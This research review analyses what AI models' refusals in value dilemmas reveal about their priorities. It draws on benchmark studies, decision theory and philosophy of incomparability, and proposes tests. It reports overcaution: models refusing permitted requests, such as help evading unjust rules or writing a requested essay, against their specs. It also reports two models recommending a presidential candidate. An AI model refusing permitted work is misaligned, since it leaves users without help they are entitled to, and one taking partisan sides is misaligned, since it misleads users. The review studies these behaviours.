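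Several models may refuse the same request even when the spec's rules don't call for it. All five of the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this a breach of the spec's principles on open discussion, and note that in its similar example about a tobacco company, the model is supposed to write the requested business plan without raising moral concerns. However, the refusals do fit the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The models may have put accuracy ahead of presenting all views, or they may just have been trained to avoid misinformation about vaccines.

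Some models took sides where most would not. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose and demanded one-sided reasons, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Zhang and colleagues list both replies as outliers, meaning that each differed sharply from the replies of at least nine of the other eleven models, and they call Grok's a clear case of misalignment. An ordinary test of political preferences might have scored these two answers and dropped the rest as refusals.

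### How twelve models handled conflicting values

These examples come from a collection of value conflicts that Zhang and colleagues built from 3,307 values. Huang and colleagues had extracted these values from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude in *Values in the Wild*. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write a user question for each pair that would force a trade-off between the two values. The models then rewrote each question so that the user leaned strongly towards one value or the other.

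In one query, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. This query sets "task adherence" against "business optimization". In another query, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. After removing incomplete and refused attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 queries.

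Twelve models answered each query in their own words. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for each of the query's two values, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour), and a language model scored the twelve answers on both scales. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each scale and took the larger of the two. More than 70,000 queries produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

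A refusal gets a score on these scales like any other reply. That makes sense for the shoplifting story, where a refusal clearly serves one of the two values, but it would work badly for the kidney question, where a refusal helps neither patient.

The researchers took the queries with the most disagreement and classified each refusal as a complete rejection, a firm rejection with an explanation, or a soft rejection with alternatives. OpenAI's o3 gave direct refusals much more often than the other models, whereas Claude models usually gave at least a brief explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with less than 10% of these requests.

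Refusals also varied by subject. OpenAI's models more often gave a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", to queries about chemical risks, while Claude 4 Opus did so for biological risks because of its filter. A model's overall refusal rate therefore depends partly on how many chemistry or biology questions the researcher included.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose the queries on which models disagreed most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet surely complies with far more than 10% of ordinary requests. The collection also contains few truly dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, because the models used to generate the queries often refused to write such questions.

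### Whether disagreement reveals gaps in the rules

Zhang and colleagues argue that models disagree where the rules are contradictory or vague. To test this, they had three language models judge whether replies from the five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. They looked especially for queries on which all five failed, because perhaps no reply to those queries could have satisfied the rules.

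The table gives their results for three samples of 1,000 queries. A model "fails" on a query if most of the judges rated its reply non-compliant or ambiguous. The last column, calculated from the other two, takes the queries on which at least one model failed and gives the share on which all five did.

| Queries | At least one model fails | All five fail | All five fail, if at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
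| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

All five models fail 4.6 times as often in the bottom row as in the top one, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of flaws in the spec. But most of the increase occurs because queries in the bottom row more often make at least one model fail. Once one has failed, the probability that all five have is only slightly higher in the bottom row than in the top (6.2% compared with 4.6%), and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. High disagreement is therefore a good way to find queries on which some model breaks the rules, but it is less clearly a way to find those on which the rules can't be followed.

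The rate at which all five of OpenAI's models failed rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement among them to 9.7% at the highest. The same check would be worth running on those figures.

The judges often disagreed about the same replies. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model refused to use modern slang and emojis to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust. Gemini judged the refusal acceptable because the spec allows a model to push back politely, like a conscientious employee, but Claude judged it a breach because the spec lets users transform their own material.

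The judges' disagreement is better evidence that the spec is vague than the failure rates are, because the judges had the whole spec in front of them. If capable models can't agree on whether the rules require a refusal, we can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model was obeying its rules or breaking them.

The spec also leaves open how a model should refuse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some then suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternatives. The judges passed all of these replies, so the spec's rules don't explain the difference in helpfulness.

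### The same dilemmas, refused and answered

A refusal rate usefully describes a model only if it stays roughly the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* contains an example of a rate that did not. Two of its 20 dilemmas are versions of the same veterinary case, and the paper excludes both from its main analysis because some models refused to answer them.

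Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered these two dilemmas in an earlier round of data collection but had begun to refuse them by a later one. The refusals in the later round also depended on the reasoning setting:

| Model and setting | Type of question | Refusals on the veterinary dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Forced choice | 6,064 of 6,064 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning or low effort | Numeric rating | 471 to 479 of 480 in each setting |
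| Claude Sonnet 4.6, budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning | Numeric rating | 0 of 480 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | Forced choice | None |

The three Sonnet 4.6 settings ran over the same period, so a change in the model over time can't explain the difference between them. Longer reflection is also an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 typically used only about seven tokens of its 8,000-token budget, too few to weigh the dilemma. Something about the setting itself must have changed how the system handled the request, perhaps by changing which safeguards applied.

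The seriousness of the dilemma doesn't explain the refusals either. Sonnet 4.5 refused every veterinary question, even after the author rewrote them, but none about the other 18 dilemmas, which include assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. If it had refused because a choice was too hard or too grave, it should have refused at least some of these. More likely, some feature of the veterinary text triggers a filter or a trained habit.

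These results make it hard to give a single refusal rate for Sonnet 4.6. On the veterinary dilemmas, the rate is either zero or at least 98%, depending on the setting. Averaging the three settings gives about two thirds, which is not close to the rate in any of them. Over all 20 dilemmas, the refusals would add up to about 10% in two of the settings, but this would reflect the model refusing one case nearly every time rather than occasionally refusing across all the dilemmas.

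Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem. A researcher who recorded 475 refusals in 480 trials would calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 97.5% to 99.5% for the refusal rate. That interval accounts only for chance variation between trials on one date with one setting, so it can't be used to predict what the same model will do after the company adjusts a safeguard.

A change like this can also alter a ranking of values. Suppose a study includes only two dilemmas about animal welfare and the model begins to refuse both. If the researcher drops refusals, animal welfare disappears from the ranking, even though the model may still favor the same options. Researchers tracking a model's values over time should therefore first check that it still answers the same dilemmas.

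Other features of a model's answers can be much more stable. The study repeated identical forced-choice questions after days or weeks. Among the cases each model answered both times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* likewise found much the same style of refusal in new replies from 13 of its models. The rates of features such as apologies and offers of alternatives differed by only about three percentage points on average. So a model can be consistent in what it chooses and how it declines, even as the set of questions it refuses changes.

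### The reasons models give

If the refusal rate is unreliable, the reasons in the replies might seem a better guide to a model's values. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies the reasons for refusing the 200 harmful requests. The models failed to comply in 77% of cases, and the researchers sorted these refusals into four groups:

| Reason given for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics, such as harm, illegality or impropriety | 70% |
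| None | 23% |
| The model's own rules or policies | 6% |
| Lack of ability | 1% |

Another language model assigned these labels. They matched people's judgments in about 94% of the cases the researchers checked, so they are fairly accurate as descriptions of the text.

The reasons models state are a much weaker guide to what causes refusals. Only 6% of refusals mention a policy, yet developers deliberately train models to refuse requests of this kind, so policy must have influenced far more than 6%. A model can state an ethical reason because it learned that reason together with the refusal. Stated reasons also vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o was refusing the same sorts of request, so its lack of stated reasons is weak evidence that it was nearly indifferent to ethics.

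Refusal styles also change between model generations. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Searching for apologies, as the strict rule applied to GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem did, is therefore a less reliable way to detect refusals in newer models. A program that relied on apologies alone would miss nearly all refusals by current models, and the models would appear to have become more willing to choose.

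Models can even present a good argument for helping and then refuse anyway. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests, with the help of a language model, from users who wanted to get around a rule. In most of them the rule didn't deserve obedience, because it was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed for a justified exception. One user, for example, was a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The remaining requests were controls with fair rules.

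Across 18 model configurations, models refused 75.4% of the 19,430 requests to get around bad rules. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels without giving the help requested. The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, since they helped with only 4.2% of the controls. But they refused 59.6% of the requests about bad rules that posed no separate danger.

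In 57.5% of their replies about bad rules, the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. They did so almost as often when they refused (56.5%) as when they helped (about 61%, by subtraction). Both of these last two figures are probably too high, because the language model that labelled the replies found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. They also combine all the models, so the link between such discussion and helping might be stronger in some of them.

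Pattison and colleagues conclude that something consistently overrides the models' moral reasoning. That is plausible, especially for the GPT-5.4 models, which helped with no more than 10.8% of these requests whether or not they reasoned first. But a model could also take a good argument for helping seriously and decide that another consideration outweighs it. For example, a tenant might be right that a landlord's rule is unfair and still risk eviction by breaking it. The labels suggest that about 70% of the refusals mentioned some harm apart from breaking the rule, which would fit this explanation, although the researchers think that the figure is too high.

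### From requests for help to dilemmas

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* and *Blind Refusal* both study requests for help, so their refusal rates don't carry over to value dilemmas. Refusing to help a user evade a rule upholds the rule, at least in effect, while refusing to say which patient should get the kidney favors neither patient. A model also has less reason for caution when it gives an opinion about an imaginary case than when it gives instructions somebody might follow.

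The difference can be very large for a single model. GPT-5.4 mini refused roughly nine in ten of the requests about bad rules. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the same model responded to 18 moral dilemmas in its own words, and two language models judged that over 99% of its replies contained a clear decision. Some of those prompts required a decision, which must have helped. Even so, the model's refusals of the requests were a poor guide to its behaviour in the dilemmas.

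The findings about reasons probably do carry over, because they concern how a model's explanation relates to its answer. Suppose a model refuses the kidney question after a sympathetic paragraph about Patient B's two children. The paragraph shows that the model can recognise a parent's claim to the kidney, but not that this claim affected the refusal. The model might have written much the same reply if Patient B had no children but some other claim to the kidney.

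## When a refusal is evidence of a priority

A refusal shows a model's priorities only if the model refused because it ranks one value above another. The reply "I can't choose between these patients" has at least seven possible explanations, and only some of them involve such a ranking.

| Possible explanation | What the model might add | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Their claims are equally strong." | The two claims, as equal |
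| Incomplete preference | "Neither claim is stronger, but they aren't equal." | Nothing |
| Missing information | "I'd need to know each patient's outlook." | Nothing yet |
| Protected value | "I won't put a price on a life." | Life above money |
| Equal treatment | "Each patient should have the same chance." | Equal chances above either claim |
| Someone else's decision | "The transplant team should decide." | Proper authority above the model's own judgment |
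| Trained reflex | Anything, or nothing | Nothing |

Even when a refusal expresses a priority, it may not show how the model ranks the two values in the original dilemma. If a model refuses to choose between two patients on the grounds that both should have an equal chance, it has ranked equal treatment above both patients' claims, but a researcher still can't tell whether it gives more weight to years of life or to care for dependents.

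### Refusing to trade

A *protected value* is one that its holder will not trade for certain other values, no matter how much of them is offered. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing some trades is part of valuing a thing. In his view, someone who would consider ending a friendship for enough money doesn't really understand friendship.

In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. She separates whether a friend must refuse from whether friendship and money can be compared. A person might refuse because the two can't be compared, or because the friendship is worth far more than a million dollars. The refusal shows that the person puts the friendship before the money, but not which of these reasons is behind it.

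We can draw that conclusion because the friendship continues unless she sells it. In the kidney question, by contrast, both patients are waiting, so a refusal protects neither of them. Before treating a refusal as evidence of a priority, a researcher should ask what would happen if the model did nothing.

In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to such trades. In one of their stories, a hospital administrator decides whether to pay for a transplant that would save a young boy or to spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two children's lives, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a protected value against an ordinary one,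 and the second a tragic trade-off, because both values are protected.

Promptly refusing to consider the money in a taboo trade-off, where a protected value is set against money, can express a priority, but a refusal can't show which value comes first in a tragic trade-off, where both are protected. Raters who promptly refuse taboo trade-offs themselves could also train a model to refuse quickly, whether or not it has a protected value of its own.

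Someone can also prefer one outcome to another and still object to being the one who chooses. Amartya Sen made this point in 1997 with the example of a garden party guest who would like the most comfortable chair and will sit in it if the host leads him there, but won't rush to take it himself. A model might likewise judge that Patient A has the stronger claim to a kidney and still decline to award it. Researchers could test for this by changing who decides. If the model declines to allocate the kidney but says that the transplant team should choose Patient A, it had a preference between the patients even when it refused, and the refusal concerns its own role in the decision.

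### Telling "equal" from "can't compare"

When a person takes x and y is also available, economists usually infer that she likes x at least as much as y. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that this inference requires complete preferences. Without them, she may be undecided between x and y and take x only because she has to take something.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argued that choices can reveal whether somebody is indifferent or undecided, because a person who is indifferent between two options should treat them alike when comparing them with any third option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate the method and apply it to choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

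Suppose a model must choose between patients in pairs. Patient C is just like Patient B except for a slightly worse outlook.

| Pair | The model's forced picks |
|---|---|
| A or B | Half for each |
| B or C | Always B |
| A or C | Half for each |

If the model were indifferent between A and B, it would always pick A over C, just as it always picks B over C. It splits evenly between A and C, so A and B are not equal for this model. A researcher who saw only the first row would probably have recorded a tie.

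This test uses forced choices, so it doesn't depend on how the model words a refusal. But Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that it is crude. It registers only whether an option is ever chosen, so a model that picked x over y 99% of the time would count the same as one that split its picks evenly. They treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. Because language models' answers often vary between runs, a researcher studying them would also have to decide how many stray picks to ignore.

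Forced picks can also show how much of a refusal conceals an ordinary leaning. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues suppose that a person who feels undecided, but has to answer, does one of two things. With probability q, she reconsiders until she reaches a decision. Otherwise she picks at random. If p_A, p_B and p_0 are her chances of choosing A, choosing B and being undecided when she is free to decline, then

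P(A when forced) = p_A + p_0 × [q × p_A / (p_A + p_B) + (1 − q) / 2].

For the model in the ratio test, which picks A 30 times in 100, picks B 10 times and declines the rest, this gives 60% + 15% × q. The formula also covers results between pure guessing, at 60%, and a fully hidden leaning, at 75%. For example, a forced share of 66% gives q = 0.4. The formula applies only to an undecided chooser, because a model that refused on principle might follow a different rule when forced.

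### Careers, composers and sculptors

Philosophers make a similar argument about value itself. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) calls it the Small-Improvement Argument and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy is better than the other. Raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to the legal career would have made it the better one, so they must stand in some relation other than equality.

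One objection is that we might just be unsure which career is better. Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person can know that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She has tasted both, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. This reply is difficult to extend to language models because it relies on a person's authority about her own tastes, and models' reports of their priorities often don't match their choices.

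Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some conclude that the options are incomparable. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, think that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that these are borderline cases. Chang holds that such options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. One small step shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, although neither is more creative and they aren't equal.

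Critics have challenged Chang's assumption about small steps. For someone interpreting a refusal, though, parity and incomparability have the same immediate result, since neither option is better than the other. The disagreement matters more for judging whether the refusal was reasonable. Chang thinks a choice between options on a par may still be justified, so on her view a model that found two patients on a par would not have to refuse to choose between them.

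### Ten lives or eleven

Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two flooded towns. A model rates saving ten people in the first town and ten in the second as equal. A researcher then raises the number in the first town to eleven.

If a model is indifferent between the two original outcomes, it should now choose to save the eleven people in the first town. Saving eleven there is better than saving ten there, which is as good as saving ten in the second town. If the model still declines, either its first answer did not reflect indifference or its answers are inconsistent. It may have an incomplete preference or a principle against choosing, or it may be declining by reflex.

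A model with incomplete preferences may not prefer either of two options, but it should eventually prefer one if that option keeps improving. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how one might build an AI system with such preferences. The system has several scoring rules that weigh its objectives slightly differently, and it prefers one option to another only when all the rules rank that option higher.

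Suppose Patient A scores 10 for years of life and 4 for dependents, while Patient B scores 4 and 10. One rule weights years of life at 60% and dependents at 40%, and the other reverses the weights.

| Patient A's score for years of life | First rule, A against B | Second rule, A against B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 to 6.4 | 6.4 to 7.6 | Undecided |
| 11 | 8.2 to 6.4 | 6.8 to 7.6 | Undecided |
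| 14 | 10.0 to 6.4 | 8.0 to 7.6 | Chooses A |

The rules still conflict after the small improvement to 11, but both favour Patient A once the score passes 13. A narrow undecided range means that the model weighs the two values within fairly tight limits, even though it has no exact exchange rate between them.

In the flooded towns case, the two groups differ only in number and location, so an incomplete preference is a less likely explanation for a refusal. If a model declines to choose the eleven, some principle or reflex is probably involved. Four further questions can help identify it. The table gives the answers we would expect from a consistent model under each explanation.

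| Explanation | 11 people in one town or 10 in the other | The same 10 people, or those 10 and one more | 1,000 people or 10 | What should the rescue service do, with 1,000 or 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between equal numbers | 11 | The larger group | 1,000 | Save the 1,000 |
| Incomplete preference | Declines | The larger group | 1,000 | Save the 1,000 |
| Equal chances for every person | Lottery | The larger group | Lottery | Hold a lottery |
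| The decision belongs to the rescue service | Declines | Declines | Declines | Save the 1,000 |
| Reflex about life and death | Declines | Declines | Declines | Declines |

In the second question, saving one more person takes nothing from the other ten, so a model that prioritizes equal chances has no reason to hold a lottery. If a model still refuses, the reason is the topic or the model's own role, and the last question distinguishes between the two.

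The philosopher John Taurek defended something close to the third row in 1977. He argued that if a drug could save either one person or five others, it would be reasonable to flip a coin. Many people who believe in equal chances would abandon the lottery before the numbers reached 1,000 against 10, and a model with that milder view could appear to have an incomplete preference. Researchers could tell the two apart by making the lottery harmful, for instance by specifying that the delay will kill one person. A model that still chooses the lottery values equal chances for their own sake, since one that merely can't decide would have little reason to accept the harm.

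The researcher could also offer each action alone, asking the model whether to send the boat to the first town or decline, and then asking the same about the second. A model that accepts each offer but declines when both towns need help is responding to the conflict, like Schelling in the bookshop. If it declines both single offers, the comparison between towns can't explain its refusals.

### Whether declining counts as choosing

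There is a good case for treating at least some refusals as choices, because declining can have the same result as picking one of the actions. In the footbridge dilemma, nobody gets pushed unless somebody acts, so for a person relying on the model's answer, a refusal is hardly different from a no. When given that dilemma, o3-mini gave no instruction to push in 97% of its answers, mostly because it refused.

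Some refusals also come with a principle that the model's other answers support. In one set of kidney allocation scenarios, Hosseini and colleagues asked models and people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour. The models averaged 4.43 and the people 4.42. A failure to see that one patient was more to blame therefore can't explain why the models preferred random allocation. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models have a stable normative commitment, because extra reasoning did not make them act on blame more often.

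The consequences of a refusal are poor evidence of what caused it. When the footbridge question was reworded, o3-mini usually favoured pushing, so reading its refusals as a firm priority for not pushing would have led to the wrong prediction. A questionnaire also has no actual default outcome, because the model's reply affects no one.

Wang argues more generally that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones. He says a model's internal probabilities don't help, because an even split is compatible with all three. He is right about single choices, but his own account uses the small-improvement test to separate incomparability from equality, and supplying missing facts can often rule out ignorance. A series of well-chosen questions can therefore narrow down the explanations, though it can't prove that a model engages with the choice as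 a person would.

The follow-up questions matter more than the refusal, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's refusals of the kidney question come from a principle about equal chances, and an 80% chance that they come from reflex. If the model would refuse 95% of the time under either explanation, seeing it refuse should not change those probabilities.

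The researcher next asks about the same two patients, but with two kidneys available, so that both can be saved. A model with the principle would answer 95% of the time, and one with the reflex only 10%. If the model answers, the odds that it has the principle are multiplied by 9.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 70%.

### Five tests, and who has run them

A refusal is reasonable evidence of a priority if it is specific to one conflict, persists when the dilemma is reworded or repeated, matches the reason the model gives, responds sensibly to the stakes, and is consistent with what the model does elsewhere. Researchers have tried parts of most of these tests, but usually for other purposes and on different models.

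To test whether a refusal is specific, researchers need pairs of questions on the same topic that differ only in whether the values conflict, like the case with one kidney and the case with two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals of the veterinary dilemmas would probably fail this test. The kidney lotteries do better, since they became less common when both patients had known the risks. But nobody appears to have removed the conflict in those cases while keeping everything else the same.

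Rewording exposed several unstable refusals, including o3-mini's on the footbridge. In the kidney lotteries, changing the label of the third option affected some models but not others. Hosseini and colleagues tested repetition by running ten independent sessions per condition, and individual models often gave the same answer in most of them. Mahajan and colleagues used a setting that always selects the model's most likely output, so we can't tell from their data how often a model would switch between "Depends" and a decisive answer under ordinary sampling. They recommend that future studies model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

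When a model's stated reason for refusing is a missing fact, such as each patient's outlook, the researcher can easily test it by supplying the fact and seeing whether the model then chooses. A study of a simpler task suggests that such reasons are worth checking. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of a person's preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes couldn't answer. For example, a list showing only that the person prefers a to b and c to d doesn't settle whether she prefers a to d.

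Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when none followed from the list. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often declared two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them, apparently because they stopped searching too early. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognise unanswerable questions, but Claude also began to choose it when the answer was available.

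These questions concern other people's preferences, so the error rates don't apply to value dilemmas. But the errors show that "I can't compare these" can result from an incomplete search, and that a model may pick "not enough information" largely because it is listed as an option. A study that offers that option should include some dilemmas with all the relevant facts and one clearly better action. If the model says it lacks information there too, we can learn little from the same answer on the hard dilemmas.

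Researchers have mostly not run the test of rising stakes. A study could run the small-improvement test directly by varying the number of lives, as Mazeika and colleagues do, and including a "No preference" midpoint, as Khan and colleagues do.

Ajayi and colleagues' data on gradually improved outcomes could be used for a forced-choice version. A researcher could look for pairs in which the model kept choosing the improved outcome about 50% of the time, however much it improved. Those pairs are the most likely cases of incomplete preference, provided the model isn't just choosing by the order of the options. A rate that stayed near 0% or 100% would instead suggest a preference too strong for the improvement to affect.

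The best evidence of how models act comes from requests for help and advice. The models that Slama and colleagues tested refused more often to advise on donations involving entities the models ranked low. A reflex triggered by the subject of donations would not explain this difference.

Developers have also begun to let models opt out in their own preference tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes experiments in which the model could opt out of a task. It generally preferred harmless tasks to opting out, and opting out to harmful tasks. These refusals fairly clearly follow a priority, because the model could always opt out but did so selectively. The priority is a simple one, though, because declining a harmful task avoids the harm. In a value dilemma, a refusal usually leaves one of the values unprotected.

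The same method would work for dilemmas. Researchers could give "decline" its own Elo rating and match it separately against each action, at several levels of severity. If declining beat only one of the actions, the refusals would indicate a preference for the other. If it beat both in mild and severe cases alike, the refusals would reflect the topic or the model's own role. If its rating fell as the harm from inaction rose, the drop would show how much harm the model would accept to avoid choosing. Finally, researchers could give the model control of a simulated allocation system, tell it what happens if it does nothing, and see whether it declines in the same cases.
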